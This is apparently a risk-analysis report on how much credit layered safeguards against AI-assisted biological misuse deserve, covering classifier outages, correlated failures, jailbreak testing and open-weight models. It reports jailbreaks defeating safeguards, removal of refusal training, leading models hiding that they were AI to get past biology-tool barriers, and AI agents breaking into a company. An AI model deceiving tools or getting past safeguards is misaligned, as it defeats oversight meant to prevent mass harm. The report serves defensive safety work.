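A safeguard's failure probability is 1 while it is switched off, so even short outages limit how much credit it can earn over a year. Suppose a classifier fails in 1 in 1,000 campaigns when it is running but is off 1% of the time, or less than four days a year. If attackers arrive at random, its overall failure probability is 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.011, and the credit falls from 1,000 to about 90. Even a classifier that never failed while running could be off for only about nine hours a year and still earn a thousandfold credit. An attacker who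 notices the outage, or who keeps trying until something works, raises the failure probability further.

Withdrawing credit means recalculating the risk without the safeguard and acting on the result. If the fictional company's classifiers stop working, refusal training alone earns no credit, and the estimated frequency of attacks rises to 0.001 a year, as it did after the published jailbreak. The company can then block all questions on dangerous biology until it has repaired the classifiers, limit the model to vetted users, or accept using up its yearly allowance ten times as fast.

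After a new jailbreak, the company should withdraw the safeguard's credit against everyone who could plausibly learn the method. The credit against novices may survive for a few days if only one skilled tester knows the method, but not once it is on a public forum. Before the company restores the credit, testers who know the method should have a chance to adapt it. Blocking the published wording isn't enough, because attackers will try variations.

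Anyone who got dangerous answers during an outage still has them after the safeguard is repaired, and may need another year to use them. If the company discovers the gap late, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms, it has to correct its estimate for that period and search its records for anyone who may have exploited it.

### Defensible caps

On this evidence, a developer can defend at most about a tenfold credit for refusal training and classifiers together, and only against novices. The best public test almost supports that figure, and the developer can afford to repeat the test. A hundredfold credit would require around 300 realistic test campaigns, less than four days of outages a year, and some reason to think that attackers won't invent a method the testers missed. Even tenfold is arguably generous, since novices can copy what experts discover. It is defensible only while the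 developer keeps looking for new jailbreaks and withdraws the credit when it finds one.

Capping the credit for identity checks and bans at a threefold reduction in risk matches the failure probability of about 0.3 that Britain's nuclear regulator normally allows for a computer-based system without a full justification. The fictional company had claimed a tenfold reduction. With the lower credit, its estimate rises to 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0003 attacks a year, three times its limit, so it would have to restrict the model further or produce better evidence.

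Bounties and patching get no credit of their own because they work by keeping the other safeguards effective. Each cap below applies to a single safeguard on its own, and multiplying the caps is justified only if the safeguards fail independently.

| Safeguard | Public evidence | What is missing | Defensible cap (this report's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | Models refuse between 6% and 96% of plain dangerous requests | Jailbreaks and long conversations | No credit |
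| Refusal training and classifiers together | One high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours of bounty testing | Expert attackers, partial help, new methods | 10 against novices, none against experts |
| Identity checks and account bans | Hardly any | Attackers who use their own names or return after a ban | 3, after a test of whole campaigns |
| Access for vetted scientists only | Hardly any | Shared logins and malicious insiders | 10, with an independent audit |
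| Monitoring by staff | Hardly any | Results from simulated campaigns | 2, after such a test |
| Bounties and patching | Numbers of jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks that nobody reports | No separate credit |

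## Whether safeguards fail together or can be bypassed

A developer with two safeguards that each earn a tenfold credit would like to claim a hundredfold credit for the pair. The chance that both fail is

Pr(both fail) = Pr(A fails) × Pr(B fails, given that A has failed)

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is therefore correct only if attackers who get past safeguard A are no more likely than other attackers to get past safeguard B. They probably are more likely, because getting past one safeguard is a sign of skill.

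Suppose two safeguards have no parts in common and fail independently against any given attacker. One attacker in ten is an expert who beats each safeguard 55% of the time, and the rest are novices who beat each one 5% of the time. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01, but both safeguards actually fail at a rate of 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325, over three times as often. The failures are correlated only because experts are more likely than novices to beat each safeguard.

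### Two formulas for joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use an exact formula for two layers that face the same input:

Pr(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' failure probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the layers always fail together. When each layer fails 10% of the time, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

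| Correlation (ρ) | Both layers fail | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 53 |
| 0.25 (the experts and novices above) | 0.0325 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the credit. If the layers differ in strength, a moderate correlation can make the weaker one useless. With failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, a correlation of about 0.3 means that the weaker layer fails every time the stronger one does. Both then fail together 0.01 of the time, which is the maximum possible and the same failure rate as the stronger layer alone.

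The correlation is hard to estimate directly. It is often easier to think of a particular event that would disable both layers, such as an outage of a computer system that they share. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a paper about protecting the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for this:

Pr(both fail) ≈ *q* + (1 − *q*)*q*₁*q*₂

The common cause defeats both layers with probability *q*. The rest of the time, they fail independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂.

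In the grouped version of the fictional misuse budget, the company has two layers of its own: the model's safeguards (refusal training and classifiers) and the account controls. Each fails 0.1 of the time. Suppose a common cause also defeats both in 0.02 of campaigns. Their joint failure probability is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.03 instead of 0.01. Without safeguards, the model would add 0.02 attacks a year, and DNA suppliers miss half of the dangerous orders, so the yearly frequency becomes

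0.02 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0003

This is three times the original 0.0001, which was also the company's limit. If the account controls are given only the threefold credit suggested in the last section, the frequency rises to about 0.0005.

Counting refusal training and classifiers separately gave an estimate of one attack in a million years, but the common cause also removes most of that benefit. If it defeats all three developer-side layers 2% of the time, the estimate rises to one attack in 5,000 years. That rate, 0.0002 a year, is only a third lower than the estimate that groups refusal training and classifiers together.

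*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods for making AI systems behave well, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. It concludes that developers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails for different reasons. In the fictional case, adding a layer that stops only half of attackers but is immune to the common cause would cut the joint failure probability from 0.03 to 0.015. Adding a layer that normally stops 99% of attackers but is vulnerable to the common cause would cut it only to 0.02.

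The figure of 0.02 is invented, but shared causes of failure exist. People who came in through Anthropic's contractor platforms while the classifiers were off often faced weak vetting too. A shared logging system that failed for one week a year would produce a figure of about 0.02 if the classifiers and account controls both depended on it and attackers arrived at random times.

### Programs written by different people

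In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority result. Engineers once hoped this would make software failures independent, because they assumed that people who worked separately would make different mistakes. If they did, critical systems could combine several ordinary programs instead of relying on one nearly perfect one. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings.

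*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases.

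The programs were very reliable. Of the 27, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Two teams building safeguards for an AI model might similarly overlook the same unusual route to a weapon.

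The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

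Showing that two very reliable programs fail independently is harder still. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require. AI developers would face this problem even at much higher failure rates. If two safeguards each failed in 1% of campaigns and their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of campaigns. Confirming with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than that would take about 30,000 campaigns without a joint failure, or 1.2 million hours of testing at 40 hours per campaign.

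### Seven safeguards tested together

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure joint failure of safeguards on language models. They put seven safeguards around a small open model and had automated adversaries try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a guard model, which works much like the classifiers that developers use. The others included text filters and detectors that read the model's internal signals.

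They point out that "failing together" can mean three things:

- The same harmful requests get past both safeguards when the adversary attacks each one separately, with wording chosen for that safeguard.
- Both safeguards miss the same piece of text.
- An adversary who attacks the complete system gets an answer.

The formula with ρ describes two safeguards that receive the same text. A company wants to know how often attacks on the complete system succeed, and it can't learn that by testing the system's parts separately.

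On the first meaning, the safeguards seemed strongly related, but most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard was in place. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model several times with no safeguard, and those runs were about as strongly correlated with each other, at 0.620 on average. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094. No pair was distinguishable from repeat runs on an unprotected model.

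This means that the experiment could not trace the safeguards' shared failures to any particular pairing, not that the safeguards failed independently. In the students' programs, too, some shared failures may have come from the difficulty of the problem.

When the safeguards saw the same text, four of the seven passed nearly all of the adversary's prompts and left the model's answers unchanged. Two of these four had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked anything. A developer who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that the two shared a flaw.

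Tests of the complete system were the most discouraging. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, while the best of the six alone let through 65%. Multiplying the six individual rates would have predicted 14%. This is far too low, partly because the unprotected model already resisted about a quarter of the attacks, and multiplication counts this resistance six times. A more careful method, counting the requests that had beaten all six safeguards in separate tests, predicted 47%, which was still too optimistic.

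The complete system, which included the guard model, let 2% of attacks succeed, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the extra safeguards made the system refuse many more harmless requests. It refused 83 of 100, whereas only 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone.

How much the guard model helped depended on the adversary. It cut one adversary's success rate about 25-fold, from 74% with no safeguard to 3%. A second adversary worked differently and made about one-thirtieth as many tries. It was weaker overall, but the guard model cut its success rate by only about a seventh, from 22% to 19%. A developer who had tested against only the first adversary might have claimed far too much credit for the guard model.

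These results don't provide a correlation that a developer could use in a risk budget. The two models tested, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small and date from 2023. Attacks on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, succeeded too rarely for the comparison between pairs to be informative. Every attack was a single message, and the study included no identity checks or bans. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not determine why the safeguards failed together. They had expected the main reason to be that all seven protect the same model, but the difficulty of the requests explained most of the pattern, and the choice of requests or the automated grading might explain some of the rest. Their method works worst for very good safeguards, on which a safety case would most depend, because they fail too rarely for anyone to measure a correlation.

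The study supports treating refusal training and classifiers as one layer and testing them together, as the grouped budget does. A developer that measures how often campaigns defeat the complete product doesn't need to know how correlated the failures of its parts are.

### Pairs with better grounds for independence

Testers can't try some combinations of safeguards together. For example, they can't attempt a real biological attack to see whether classifiers, identity checks and DNA suppliers would all fail. For these combinations, the developer has to argue that the safeguards fail independently, by looking for causes that could make several fail at once.

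Sakharov warns against mistaking redundancy or diversity for independence. Redundancy means more than one layer can do the job, and diversity means the layers work in different ways. Diversity helps against some shared causes of failure, but diverse layers can still depend on the same part. At the collider, several kinds of sensor can detect a dangerous beam, but they may all rely on the same equipment to remove it.

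By this test, classifiers and account bans are a poor pair if the company uses classifier alerts to decide whom to ban, even though one blocks text and the other removes people. An attacker who never triggers the classifiers will also keep his account, so one trick defeats both layers, just as a stuck gauge disabled both the level control and the alarm in the petrol-tank example. A company that wants separate credit for bans needs some other way to find attackers, such as tips from outsiders or signs that several accounts belong to one person.

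There is more reason to expect classifiers and identity checks to fail independently, because wording a question to get past a classifier doesn't help anyone forge a passport. But they can still fail together. If a company exempts trusted customers from its classifiers, someone who steals a trusted customer's login gets past both.

Classifiers and DNA order screening are a better pair still. One examines conversations, and the other examines physical orders. Different organisations run them, so an outage or a careless manager at the AI company doesn't affect the DNA supplier. Even so, at least four shared causes could remain:

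- The model may help the attacker with the next barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, includes evading DNA screening among its tasks, and it recommends that developers restrict this ability for everyone.
- Both layers may rely on lists of known dangers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers this well beyond today's best AI systems. A classifier trained on a similar list could miss the same organism.
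- The attacker may have a legitimate job in a laboratory, which gives him a plausible reason both to ask the questions and to place the order.
- An expert attacker is more likely than a novice to beat both, as in the example at the start of this section.

Help from the model matters most for the calculation, because only attackers who have already beaten the company's safeguards get it. If screening misses half of dangerous orders overall, but 80% of those from people the model has helped, the frequency in the reworked budget rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0005 a year.

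Barriers in other software may have a similar weakness. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether specialised biology programs could block AI agents from using them for harmful purposes. The barriers didn't work, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented that they were AI systems. A developer therefore shouldn't count such a barrier as independent of its own model's behaviour.

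Companies can also change how likely their safeguards are to fail together. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks and says today's safeguards are scattered among companies, governments and countries and weren't designed to work together. Two of the nine involve monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. If an AI company could warn DNA suppliers about a suspicious customer, those suppliers would be more likely to stop someone who had already got past its classifiers. But if DNA suppliers relaxed their checks for customers whom the AI company had approved, one false identity would defeat both the company's checks and the suppliers'.

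### Models that anyone can download

An attacker may not need to defeat any of these safeguards if another model would serve the same purpose. The easiest alternative may be an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and change it. Some company-hosted models are also poorly protected, as SecureBio's test of refusals showed.

Most of the developer's layers of protection no longer work once a user has downloaded the model. The user can switch off any separate classifier, and the developer has no account to ban. Refusal training remains in the model, but users can remove it with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which argues against restricting open models, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this takes minutes. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty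 trivial and low-cost". Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make safeguards that resist tampering.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting downloads misses the real problem, because some companies also let customers retrain closed models, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. This is a fair warning to those companies, but they can inspect what customers train, close accounts or stop offering the service, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

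This alternative is more useful to an attacker if downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones, and the gap seems small. RAND found that the models it tested were "quite comparable" to frontier models. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. The tasks it cites include rebuilding software, so this self-assessment is weak evidence about biology.

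A small gap in test scores also doesn't mean downloadable models are already dangerous. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She points out that getting information from a model is one small step in an attack, which still requires materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent.

Developers of downloadable models can take precautions only before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data and testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to do harm. Few developers seem to test thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one family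 met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

Open-weight models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models, without a company watching, to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. The risks of misuse through open-weight and closed models are therefore not fully independent.

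There are still good reasons to release such models. In a July letter reported by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

### A floor under total risk

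Suppose there is a downloadable model that would add 0.004 to an attacker's chance of success, compared with 0.01 for unrestricted help from the fictional company's model. There are again 2 attempts a year, and DNA suppliers miss half of dangerous orders from users of either model. Every attacker tries the company's model first and, if its safeguards hold, switches to the downloadable one. The company's own layers fail together with probability *J*, so the total number of extra attacks a year is

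2 × 0.5 × [*J* × 0.01 + (1 − *J*) × 0.004]

| Situation | Extra attacks a year from both models |
|---|---|
| The company's model has no safeguards (*J* = 1) | 0.0100 |
| Its two layers share a common cause (*J* = 0.03) | 0.0042 |
| Its two layers are independent (*J* = 0.01) | 0.0041 |
| Its safeguards are ten times better (*J* = 0.001) | 0.0040 |
| It withdraws its model | 0.0040 |
| *J* = 0.01, and DNA suppliers miss 10% of dangerous orders instead of 50% | 0.0008 |

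The company's safeguards are worth having because they cut the total by more than half. But further changes to its own model cannot bring the total below 0.004 a year, 40 times its limit. If the company counted only the risk it adds to what the downloadable model already causes, it would report about 0.00006 a year and meet the limit. Better DNA screening would lower the total much more, because attackers on both routes have to order DNA.

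The floor would be lower if some attackers could not run a downloadable model or did not think of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated users remain a concern. If only half of the attackers the company stops switched to the downloadable model, the total would be about 0.002 a year.

The capability of the downloadable model matters more. If it added only 0.0001 to an attacker's chance of success, the floor would be 0.0001 a year, and the company's own safeguards would again make a large difference. A common cause that raised their probability of joint failure from 0.01 to 0.03 would then double the total risk, from 0.0002 to 0.0004 a year. With the more capable downloadable model, the same common cause raises the total by only about 3%. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

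The floor is also likely to rise as downloadable models improve. If a downloadable model matched the fictional company's model a year from now, the total would reach 0.01 attacks a year, however good the company's safeguards were. Until then, those safeguards would allow time to strengthen barriers that apply to every model, such as DNA screening. RAND warns that some of the measures it proposes will take years to build, and that several will lose their effectiveness if the United States adopts them alone.
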